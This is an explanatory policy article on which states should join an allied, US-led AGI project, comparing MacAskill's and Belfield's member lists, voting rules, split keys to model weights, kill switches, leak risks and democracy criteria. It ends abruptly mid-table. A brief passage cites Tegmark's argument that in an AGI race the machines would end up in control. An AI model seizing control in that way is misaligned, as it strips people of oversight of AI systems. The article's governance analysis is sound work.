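# Which countries should belong to an allied AI project

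## What an allied AI project is and what membership would grant

An allied AI project is a proposed joint effort by the United States and other governments to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The governments would sponsor and oversee the project, though private companies would probably do most of the building. As of December 2026, no such project exists. Writers on AI policy have proposed several versions, and they tend to start with the United States, its closest intelligence partners, and a few countries that make chips or chipmaking machines. There is much less agreement on which other countries should join. The choice of members matters because each would hold formal rights in the project, and the other governments could not take all of those rights back if they came to regret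 admitting it.

### The basic terms

The definition of AGI above comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He notes that it is much more demanding than what some people mean by the term. A system that matched human experts but cost more than hiring them would not count. After AGI, an allied project would build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans.

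A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models with the same computing power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that these secrets might soon be worth as much to Western labs as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. He also thought someone could explain the essentials in a one-hour call. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI.

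A thief can copy model weights over a network, and an employee can carry secrets out in memory. Nobody can copy compute that way, but the government of the country where it is located can seize it or cut its power.

### Members, suppliers, investors, hosts and customers

Most countries that matter to AI development today have a commercial tie to it but no formal rights. Some supply inputs, as the Netherlands does through ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. Others invest money or host data centres, providing land and electricity. The United Arab Emirates does both. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is a partner in Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan that OpenAI announced with SoftBank and Oracle, and a related site in the Emirates has a planned eventual capacity of five gigawatts. Neither investing nor hosting by itself gives a country a vote on what OpenAI trains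 or a copy of the weights.

A customer buys access to finished models, which lasts only as long as the seller and its government allow. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the G7 governments proposed a "trusted partnership" to the heads of AI companies in the hope of sharing frontier models. By then the US government had told one of those companies, Anthropic, to disable access to two of its models. A member with a vote on deployment could have contested an order like that from inside the project, whereas a customer can only ask for access.

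However, a supplier that nobody can replace may have more influence than a member with a small vote. MacAskill lists threats that the chip-supplying states could make to get a better deal from the United States, such as withholding chipmaking machines or selling them to China.

### The five rights

Membership can include five rights: a vote, a copy of the weights or a share of the key to them, access to the algorithmic secrets, project compute on the member's territory, and a share of the returns. MacAskill's plan is detailed enough to show how most of these would work. It is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He expects many of his specifics to be wrong and offers them to give others something definite to criticise.

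**A vote.** In his plan, votes depend on investment, and the United States holds a bare majority, so it can settle ordinary questions alone. Other members have real influence only over a list of major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (those in the project from the start, with rights that later members lack). The list includes which company gets the development contract, what constraints apply to the values the AI learns, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this limit is deliberate, because influence over a few decisions would secure most of the benefits of an international project and Washington is more likely to accept this arrangement. A candidate state should therefore look at the list of major decisions before its share of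 the votes.

A full copy of the model's weights is the most dangerous right to grant, because its holder can run the model without asking anyone and a single well-placed spy can pass it on. MacAskill would encrypt the weights and give each founding member part of the key, so that unlocking the model would take two-thirds of them, or six of the nine he suggests. Any four could block it, and no government, including the United States, could unlock it alone. He proposes this only "if technically feasible". A computer running a model normally needs the weights in usable form, so a divided key protects a stored model better than a running one. The plan also gives the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres, in case the United States tries to take full control of them once AGI exists.

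The draft treaty does not guarantee that a member's scientists may see the project's algorithmic secrets, meaning how the training works. The new organisation would own the intellectual property, and the listed benefits of membership are profits, influence over decisions and the ability to buy frontier chips. Governments would probably ask for this access anyway, since researchers who had worked on the training runs would take home knowledge that would outlast the project.

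Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding member countries. A country that hosts a company's data centre also has compute on its land, but the company can build its next one elsewhere. The project would be obliged to place a share of its compute in its founding member countries as a group. If the alliance broke up, those countries would still have the chips.

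Members receive profits in proportion to what they invest. This right is the easiest to extend to non-members, because paying dividends reveals no secrets. MacAskill reserves a tenth of the equity for all countries "in good standing", including non-members, meaning those that have not attacked a member or trained very large models without permission. Half of that tenth is split equally among those countries and half by population. Companies can also buy non-voting equity.

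If Singapore bought 2 percent of the equity after the founding, it would get 2 percent of the votes and profits, a seat on the board (open to every country with more than 1 percent of the investment) and the ability to buy frontier chips. It would get no part of the encrypted weights, no access to the kill switches and no project data centre. Major decisions would need two-thirds of all votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, and Singapore's votes would count only towards the first requirement. It would also need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations, a threshold the project could change. Singapore would be a member with two of the five rights, the two that are easiest to reverse. The project could suspend a vote or stop a dividend if a member turned hostile, but it could not take back a copied file or a method that someone had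 learned.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea in its current form comes largely from Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He wanted a tight alliance of democracies around this core. Britain would contribute DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO members and other core democratic allies a broader industrial base. His precedent was the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent.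 The rest of the world, including non-democracies, would get a separate offer of a share in the peaceful benefits in exchange for not pursuing superintelligence.

The argument for the alliance depends on the size of its lead. Aschenbrenner held that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that a lead of only months might be enough. He therefore expected any early arms-control treaty to be unstable, because a state that cheated could pull ahead before the others reacted. In a close race, nobody would dare to stop and fix a safety problem. A coalition would have time to do so if it were two years ahead rather than two months, for example by delaying six months at a critical point or by moving a large fraction of its compute to safety research.

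If that is right, it is also a reason to choose members carefully. Aschenbrenner thought China could easily steal weights and secrets from the American labs as they were at the time, and that this would wipe out the lead. By his reasoning, a state that adds money or electricity but makes theft easier could leave the alliance worse off. He did not apply this reasoning to individual countries, beyond insisting that the computing clusters belong in the United States and not in "dictatorships that offer easy money".

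*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog post that checks his forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026, found that most of his predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, while most of the political ones were unfulfilled or reversed. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. A presidential order of November 2025, the Genesis Mission, used the language of the Manhattan Project but put national laboratories to work on AI for science. The US government loosened its controls on chip exports and, also that November, authorised 70,000 advanced chips for two Gulf companies. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so these findings are provisional. MacAskill and the AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield have nonetheless taken up the proposal, and both have suggested lists of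 members. Forethought, which published MacAskill's list, does not currently plan to take the work much further.

Whether an allied project is a good idea depends on the alternative. MacAskill argues that, compared with a project run by the US government alone, it would restrain any single government tempted to use AGI to entrench itself, would have more legitimacy (acceptance by those affected that it has the right to decide), and might lengthen the lead by pooling resources. It would also be more bureaucratic, and having more participants would make secrets harder to keep. Compared with regulated private companies, he expects less racing and perhaps better security, but also more concentrated power and less innovation. He thinks a United Nations project would be more legitimate and likelier to include China, but less feasible and more prone to deadlock. He tentatively favours the allied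 project. However, the benefits and drawbacks he lists probably do not grow at the same rate as members are added. A handful of governments can already act as a check on the US government, while every further member adds people and networks to secure, so the reasons for having an allied project do not by themselves justify a large one.

### Where things stood in December 2026

Private companies build the frontier models, and their commitments to the US government are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord asks for: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour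 during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) found only a vague reference to future laws in it. A White House task force is now implementing the accord and may let the companies set up their own regulatory body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). None of the four layers gives any government, American or foreign, a vote or a copy of the weights.

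Governments have made more progress on shared rules than on building AI together. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition on AI rules and standards, but *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported no binding outcome. In September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. The states that an allied project would start from were split on this call. Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands signed it, while the United States, Britain and Japan did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a separate global agreement through the G20 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks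 global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

Two initiatives that Washington does support also do not include joint development. Pax Silica is a coalition on AI and chip supply chains. In June, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) described its growth. *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (IANS, 2026) describes the other initiative, which concerns AI for scientific discovery and researchers' access to computing.

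A European venture without the United States is the closest any governments have come to developing frontier AI together. The French presidency announced it on 2 December 2026, in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Seven countries are setting up a non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Lab, which combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion, gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start, and describes the lab's purpose as reducing reliance on American and Chinese providers. MacAskill had suggested that America's allies might threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" to bargain their way into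 a US-led project. He also projected that the largest single training run would cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The lab has roughly a thousandth of that, probably too little to worry the US government.

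## Proposed member lists and how they divide the votes

Two published plans for an allied project name possible members and explain who would make the decisions. William MacAskill's plan, which Forethought published in January 2026, has nine founding members: the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, leading AI companies and allied liberal democracies, such as Britain, the EU's NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Neither plan names India, Israel or any Gulf state.

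### Trust, chips and democracy

MacAskill uses two rules to pick founders. The Five Eyes countries qualify because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four qualify because nobody can make advanced chips without them, which gives them what he calls "hard power" over AI development. The Netherlands has ASML, German firms make the mirrors and lasers inside ASML's machines, and Japan and South Korea supply materials, equipment and memory chips. New Zealand qualifies only under the first rule. France satisfies neither rule and is not on the list. Taiwan easily satisfies the second, but MacAskill leaves it out only to make China more likely to take part.

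Belfield would limit membership to democracies that are American allies. Read broadly, that could admit some thirty states, and he does not say how many he wants. He expects chips and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and East Asia, AI researchers from Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia.

MacAskill also favours democracies. He thinks each government in a coalition will fear losing power to the others and insist on checks, and that the typical democratic leader is much less likely to want a dictatorship than a leader chosen at random. However, his preference for democracies applies only to the founders. Any government that accepts the rules can buy shares later, and he wants China to do so. Belfield would keep adversaries out entirely because of the risk of espionage and theft. This disagreement matters more than the one about Taiwan, because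 governments that buy shares in MacAskill's plan get votes.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) distinguishes two possible purposes for an international AI institution. One is to unite like-minded states, which makes the group more cohesive but keeps it small. The other is to build the widest possible coalition, even though its members will share few values. Belfield's project is of the first kind. MacAskill tries to combine the two by putting a small group in charge and letting everyone else buy shares, so his voting rules have to provide much of the cohesion that Belfield gets from strict membership rules.

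### Belfield's members would have no votes

Belfield considers three ways for members to decide together: consensus, a majority with one vote per state, or votes that depend partly on money, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects Washington to reject all three, because each could produce deadlock or leave the United States in the minority. The US government would therefore make the decisions, after notifying or consulting the others. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, object to decisions, and leave.

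The strength of a state's threat to leave depends on what it can still withhold. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American agencies would run their security. The Netherlands could stop shipping machines for the next cluster, but a state that had contributed only money would have little to withhold, because its money would already have been spent on chips in the United States. Belfield thinks that allies shut out by Washington might build their own project, and that this possibility gives them some leverage. But he calls it very much a second-best option and doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American protection for it.

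Belfield's members might get something MacAskill's founders would not, a complete copy of the model. Belfield describes two ways to share a finished model. The project could run it centrally and sell access, or it could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country, which would adapt the model and offer it locally under monitoring. He compares the second arrangement, which would give members the complete model, to a central enrichment plant shipping uranium fuel to power stations. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can notice missing fuel, but a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place. This arrangement could therefore require more trust in allies than MacAskill's plan, even though it gives them less say, with no vote.

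Belfield supports the allied project by ranking it against two alternatives, private companies and a national US project, on seven properties. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. It comes second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility. Private companies come first on feasibility and last on legitimacy, security and safety. The national project comes last on avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse.

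The ranks are Belfield's own judgements. He does not weight the properties, and he does not expect the exercise to settle the debate. He also ranks one allied project without asking how the ranks would change as it grew, which matters more for choosing members. For example, he argues that an allied project would help keep the peace because a rival would worry less about a surprise attack, since no leader could easily persuade several allies and companies to join one in secret. Four or five allies would probably be enough for that. Extra members would more likely hurt security and feasibility, where the project already ranks behind an alternative. Belfield's example of the security risk is Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who spied for the Soviet Union inside the Manhattan Project, although Belfield adds that several Americans spied for Moscow too.

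### When the United States would need other votes

The votes could matter a great deal in MacAskill's plan. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the board of the first successful project might end up with ultimate control over its AI systems, and that those systems could give the board a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. The treaty would be replaced within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. By then, the states that controlled the board would be in a strong position to write the new treaty.

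The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent together. Another 10 percent would be for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to new members and companies. The United States could decide ordinary questions with its majority, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders.

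Whether the United States can reach two-thirds of the votes alone depends on how much of the other equity carries votes. Companies' shares carry none. MacAskill does not say whether the reserved 10 percent votes. It probably would not, because the benefits he lists for non-members include profits but no influence over decisions. The possibilities look like this, counting each percent of equity as one vote:

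| Equity that votes, besides the founders' | Total votes | US share | Further votes the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 78% | 0 |
| The reserved 10% | 77 | 68% | 0 |
| The 23% for sale, if states buy all of it | 90 | 58% | 8 |
| Both | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

If all the equity is voted, the United States is 14.7 votes short. The eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and Germany, have 15 votes between them, so the United States would need nearly all of those votes or some from newer members. The support of a single state that bought 15 percent of the equity would also be enough, because that state would have as many votes as the eight combined.

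If companies buy everything on sale and the reserve does not vote, the United States has 52 of 67 votes, enough to meet the two-thirds rule alone. Countries outside the founding group would have to hold more than 11 votes for the rule to restrain it. MacAskill wants to sell the shares in stages to pay for successive training runs, so the United States would start with a two-thirds majority and lose it only if enough other states bought in. In this narrow sense, admitting more states limits American power, which gives Washington a reason to prefer that companies buy the shares.

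Until then, the only check on the United States in major decisions is that two-thirds of the founders must agree. With nine founders, the United States needs the agreement of five others. Each founder counts once, whatever it has invested, so New Zealand would count as much as Japan even if it invested too little to earn a seat on the board. The state that bought 15 percent would not count at all, because it is not a founder.

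However, the draft treaty that MacAskill appends to his plan omits this requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes on major decisions. If companies held the shares on sale and the reserve did not vote, the United States could deploy a model, release its weights or amend the treaty without any other country's consent. The draft also omits the divided key to the weights and the shared kill switches. MacAskill meant the draft to spell out his proposal in more detail, so these omissions are probably oversights. But a government that signed it as written would give up most of the protection the plan offers.

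The specific numbers deserve only modest confidence because Forethought's background research on voting was thin. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) took a non-specialist about 20 hours, and much of its information came from conversations with language models.

### What extra founders would change

Adding founders changes how many must agree and how many can block:

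| Founders | Must agree | Can block |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 11 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 5 |

Apart from the United States, MacAskill's founders fall into two groups of four: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in one, and the chip-supplying states in the other. Either group can block a major decision by itself, because the United States and the other group make up only five of the nine founders and need at least one more country.

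Adding one or two founders would leave this arrangement intact, but adding three would end it. With twelve founders, the United States, the four other Five Eyes countries and the three newcomers would make eight, enough to act over the combined objections of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The chip suppliers would then have good reason to resist three new founders who usually sided with Washington, even if all three were trustworthy. They would have less reason to object to one or two, but each new founder would still make agreement harder by raising the number who must consent.

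The same count applies to the key to the encrypted weights. However, the United States has no veto over the key, although it can veto any decision by voting against it. Six of the eight other founders could combine their parts and unlock the model without American consent if they had the encrypted file. They might well have it, since half of the project's compute would be on their territory. With twelve founders, any eight of the eleven others could do the same. Doing so would break the project's rules, and the eight allies on MacAskill's list seem unlikely to try it. Still, the United States would have to consider whether each additional founder might join such a group.

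Adding members later would also be a problem, because standard methods of dividing a key fix the number of parts needed to rebuild it when the key is divided. If the project grew from nine members to twelve, it could issue new parts and require eight of them, but any six founders who had secretly kept their old parts could still open old copies of the model. The project would therefore have to settle who the founders are before it encrypted anything valuable.

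MacAskill's proposed sequence also favours an early decision. A few democracies would form a coalition, bargain with the United States as a group, and invite other countries only after reaching a deal. A small group can agree faster, and the allies get better terms if they negotiate together. A state that wanted to be a founder would therefore have to persuade the other allies before the talks with the United States ended.

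### Limits on training outside the project

Members would also need approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, and would have to accept oversight to show that the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. The same threshold would apply to outside countries that want to stay in good standing.

That threshold is too high for the models of 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than a tenth of MacAskill's threshold. McCandlish warned that even a limit of 10^26 could miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for regulation since June. Under the draft treaty, a country could train a model as good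 as most of these without permission and still receive the treaty's dividends.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, called the news "really bad" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that the larger model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January would use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If so, the draft's threshold would cover the next generation of models but not most of the current one.

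Lowering the number would help for a while, but compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages and from data that other models generate, and regulators often leave the compute for these out of the total. One alternative is to limit how well a model predicts text after the first stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees advantages in this measure but also three drawbacks. Belfield's proposals depend on compute as well. He assumes that more of it will keep driving progress and concedes that large algorithmic improvements would make his proposals much less compelling.

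MacAskill's list of major decisions includes neither changes to the treaty's threshold nor the approval of individual training runs. If both count as ordinary questions, the United States could settle them alone. Britain or Japan would then need Washington's permission for any large training run at home, and Washington could lower the threshold whenever it liked. This is a heavy obligation for a founder with perhaps 2 percent of the votes, and a candidate state could reasonably ask to add both questions to the list.

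### Who could keep a state out

Belfield does not describe a procedure for admitting members, but the US government makes the decisions in his plan, so it would presumably choose them. The one formal condition he suggests is that members might first have to join an agreement among states to track their advanced chips and not use them for excessively risky training runs.

Under MacAskill's procedure, any government that offers the necessary investment and accepts the rules can join as an ordinary member unless the existing members vote to exclude it. Exclusion is a major decision, so it needs two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. If the United Arab Emirates applied to buy 5 percent soon after the project began, the United States would have enough votes to refuse, but it would also need five other founders to agree. Any four founders that wanted the money could bring the Emirates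 in over American objections. Once states outside the founding group held more than 11 votes, the United States could no longer count on having enough votes of its own to refuse the next applicant.

An ordinary member would not get part of the key, so the direct risk to the weights is small. But it would vote on every later major decision, including whether to exclude anyone else.

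## How to test a candidate: contribution, substitutes, leak risk and form of government

MacAskill and Belfield name the states they would start with, but neither gives a method for judging the next state that asks to join. Six questions, taken in this order, cover most of what a government would need to know:

1. What would the state bring? The answer should be something specific, such as a machine, a power supply, a group of researchers or a sum of money. Political support counts too, as long as it is clear whose acceptance of the project would change.
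2. How quickly could the project replace it? Finding another investor might take weeks. Finding a second maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines might take more than a decade.
3. Would a contract, a licence or an investment secure the same thing?
4. Which of the five rights would the state need in return? A state that wants a financial return needs dividends, and one that fears dependence on Washington may need a vote. Few states need a copy of the weights.
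5. How much would those rights add to the leak risk, meaning the chance that weights or secrets reach a rival through the member's people, networks or territory?
6. Could the other members expel the state, and what would it leave with? The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019, but it is easier to withhold aircraft than to make researchers forget a method. MacAskill's draft treaty, which Forethought published, contains no procedure for expelling a member, unless "enforcement" of the project's agreements covers it.

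The project should admit a state if, and only if, the extra benefit of membership over the best available contract outweighs the added expected harm. That harm includes the rise in the chance of a serious leak multiplied by the damage such a leak would do, along with other drawbacks of membership, such as slower decisions. People are most likely to forget the comparison with a contract. If the project could buy a state's electricity, the value of the electricity is no reason to give that state a vote.

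Norway is a trustworthy state, but it fails this test. It is a NATO ally with cheap hydroelectric power and a very large sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). But Canada, France and Sweden also have cheap power, and the project could secure Norway's through a lease and a supply contract. The fund can invest by buying shares. Giving Norway full access to weights and secrets would add some leak risk and gain the project almost nothing, so Norway should be a host or an investor.

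The Netherlands is a harder case. Nobody could replace ASML in time, but ASML already sells its machines without any treaty, so at present a contract is enough. The argument for Dutch membership is that the Dutch government might block the exports if AGI looked close and it expected to have no say in it. Giving it a vote would address that worry, and giving it a copy of the weights as well would add little. It therefore makes sense to apply the rule to each right separately rather than decide once whether a state is in or out.

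### Estimating the added leak risk

No country has yet had to guard an AGI project, so there is no track record for calculating each country's leak rate. The nearest evidence is how well each country protects other secrets. Belfield points out that the United States already shares sensitive military intelligence with its NATO allies and even more sensitive material with the Five Eyes.

Belfield also describes the security standard a member would have to meet. RAND, an American policy research organisation, defined five levels of security for model weights, and only the top two protect against a determined state. In September 2024, when he was writing, no AI company had reached even the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Reaching the top levels would mean working as some secret government facilities do. Many of these require staff to be citizens,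 or even native-born, with no close relatives in hostile countries whom a foreign government could threaten. Investigators ask staff about money, sex and drugs, and people work in windowless rooms without their own phones or laptops. A candidate state would need enough qualified people who could pass such vetting, and courts and voters who would accept it.

Simple arithmetic shows how the risks add up. Suppose that each member with full access has a 2 percent chance of a serious leak each year, and that leaks in different countries are independent. The chance that one member gets through the year safely is 0.98. The chance that all nine do is 0.98 multiplied by itself nine times, or 0.83, which leaves a 17 percent chance of at least one leak. The 2 percent is invented, and so is the 10 percent for a less secure member:

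| Members with full access | Yearly chance of at least one serious leak |
|---|---|
| 9 at 2% | 17% |
| 10 at 2% | 18% |
| 9 at 2% and 1 at 10% | 25% |
| 27 at 2% | 42% |

The single member at 10 percent adds about 8 percentage points, roughly as much as five more members at 2 percent would. Admitting one careless state could therefore do more harm than admitting several careful ones. The risk also builds up over time. Nine members at 2 percent have about a 60 percent chance of at least one leak in five years.

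The assumption of independence is probably wrong, and it could be wrong in either direction. If every member ran the same software, one flaw could expose all of them, and the number of members would matter less than it does in the table. But a hostile intelligence service would concentrate on whichever member was easiest to penetrate, so a weak member could add more risk than its past record implies, while another strong one might add almost none.

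Some members would also be riskier than others. The United States would have half the compute and probably most of the staff. Suppose its yearly risk of a leak were 20 percent and that of each of the eight other founders were 2 percent. The combined risk would be 32 percent. Removing one ally would reduce it to 31 percent, but halving the American risk would reduce it to 23 percent. If American labs are still as insecure as Belfield found them, a government worried about leaks should push to improve their security before it argues about a tenth member.

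The table is also based on members having full access. A state with only a vote and a dividend would have much less to leak. Under MacAskill's plan, even a founder would hold only part of the key to the encrypted weights, and that part would be useless to a thief on its own. A project data centre on the founder's territory and researchers who had worked on the training runs would be bigger worries.

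### What a leak would cost

A leak does less damage when rivals are close behind, because they would soon have had something similar anyway. Suppose the project leads by twelve months and a serious leak would eliminate that lead. A member that raises the yearly risk of such a leak by 8 percentage points reduces the expected lead by about one month per year. It is worth admitting only if it would add over a month more to the lead than a contract would. If the lead were three months, the reduction would be about a week per year.

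Outsiders cannot measure the lead exactly, because they can compare only released models, and a company may be holding back a stronger one. A government would therefore do better to run the calculation for several possible leads than to rely on one figure.

The harm from a leak also depends on what the thief could do with the stolen files. Model weights might be less useful to China than to a rival with plenty of chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei says China is several years behind the United States in its ability to make frontier chips in quantity. He considers chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. A thief without enough chips could run only a limited number of copies of a stolen model. Stolen algorithmic secrets would be more useful, since they would let the thief do more with the chips it had.

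An allied project should judge a candidate's leak risk by the lead the project hopes to have when it reaches AGI. The project exists to get further ahead, and if it succeeded, each leak would do more damage than it would now. States admitted now would still be members then, so a short lead today is not a good reason to admit states freely.

### Whether members must be democracies

Three premises support MacAskill's and Belfield's preference for democracies, and they differ in how well they hold up.

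MacAskill's first premise is that democracies are more likely than authoritarian governments to reflect, compromise and trade. He offers no evidence for it. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), an American organisation's annual report on political rights and civil liberties, provides some. Turkey held up Sweden's entry to NATO to make Sweden help it pursue Turkish dissidents abroad, and Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary used its position in the EU to oppose admitting Ukraine and spending on Ukraine's defence. Both governments had weakened democracy at home. But democracies also use their membership this way. Greece kept what is now North Macedonia out of NATO for about a decade because of a dispute over the name Macedonia. These examples support limiting vetoes more than they support any particular view of who should have one.

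The second premise, also MacAskill's, is that several democracies will check one another. This is plausible when the members have real votes. In Belfield's version they have none, so the check would consist mainly of the threat to leave. Mutual checking also works less well if many democracies decline at the same time, which may be happening. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, including the United States and Britain. The report is by V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from thousands of country experts.

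The third premise is that autocrats could use AI to make their rule permanent. Amodei gives the most detailed account of how. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but autonomous drones would obey. An AI system that read every message could list everyone who disagreed with the government, and a personal AI companion could shape its user's opinions over years. Amodei also worries about AI that plans strategy for a government better than any human adviser.

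This premise is the best supported of the three, but keeping an autocrat out of the project would not be enough, because he could do some of this with models bought as a customer. The main difference is that a seller can monitor how a customer uses a model and cut off access, whereas a government with its own copy of the weights can do as it likes. The premise is therefore a very good reason to refuse an autocracy the weights and the algorithmic secrets, a fairly good reason to refuse it a vote on what values the AI learns, and hardly a reason to refuse it a dividend.

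### Amodei's ranking of threats

Amodei also ranks the actors who might use powerful AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first and AI companies last. Between them, he places democracies that are competitive in AI ahead of non-democratic countries with large data centres.

His reasons concern capability as well as intentions. Most non-democracies outside China have no company that can build a frontier model. They could seize the data centres on their territory and run whatever models were there, but they could not train better ones. Democracies such as the United States can train better models, and they have laws against turning the army or the intelligence services on their own citizens. But a government might get around those laws because AI needs so few people to operate it. He adds that some of these safeguards are already eroding.

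The ranking describes countries with the access they have now, so it does not imply that a Gulf monarchy would be a safer member than Britain. Non-democratic hosts rank only third because they lack capability, much of which they would gain if they received weights and algorithmic secrets. But the ranking does undermine the assumption that a project is safe once all its members are democracies. The United States would have the most AI capability of any member of an allied project, and it fits Amodei's second category well.

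His solution is to arm democracies with AI but limit what they may do with it. He regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate and wants extreme caution about autonomous weapons. An allied project could make these limits a condition of membership, so that even a democracy could be excluded for its conduct.

### Critics of the division

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* rejects Amodei's division of the world into democracies and autocracies. It argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic, and that other countries should worry about whether a state is aggressive. By that standard, it considers the United States far more dangerous than China, citing the wars after 2001 and the seizure of Venezuela's president. It also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, others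 see a threat and arm too, and everyone ends up less safe.

One reply is that repression at home and aggression abroad go together. Freedom House says that autocracies have become "more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad", and describes them cooperating to weaken international institutions and election monitoring. But its scores measure the rights of individuals within each country, not how governments behave towards their neighbours, so they cannot settle the question. A better reply, from research on war, is that established democracies have very rarely fought one another, although they have often fought other states. That matters for a coalition whose members would have to trust each other with dangerous technology, but it is less reassuring to countries outside the coalition.

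Amodei would also answer that internal repression matters in itself. Even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people, perhaps permanently. I find no answer to this point in the magazine's argument.

The sensible response to the critics is to add aggression as a criterion. A state's past conduct is evidence of what it will do with new power. So is its form of government, because elections, courts and a legislature make it harder for a leader to act recklessly. But a strict rule against aggressive states would be of limited use, because applying it to the United States would end the project.

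The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that no humans would win a race between the United States and China to build AGI, because the machines would end up in control. If he is right, the membership rule hardly matters, because joining the race would be a mistake for any coalition.

### What the ratings show

V-Dem's liberal democracy score runs from 0 to 1 and combines fair elections with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. V-Dem also sorts countries into four types. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections, and a liberal democracy adds effective courts, an effective legislature and protected liberties. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections without enough freedom for them to be fair. A closed autocracy does not elect its executive in multiparty elections at all. The table gives the ratings for 2025, with Brazil and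 South Africa as examples from the Global South:

| State | Type, Nord and colleagues | Liberal democracy score | Status, Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | 0.74 | Free |
| Taiwan | Liberal democracy | 0.70 | Free |
| Brazil | Electoral democracy | 0.70 | Free |
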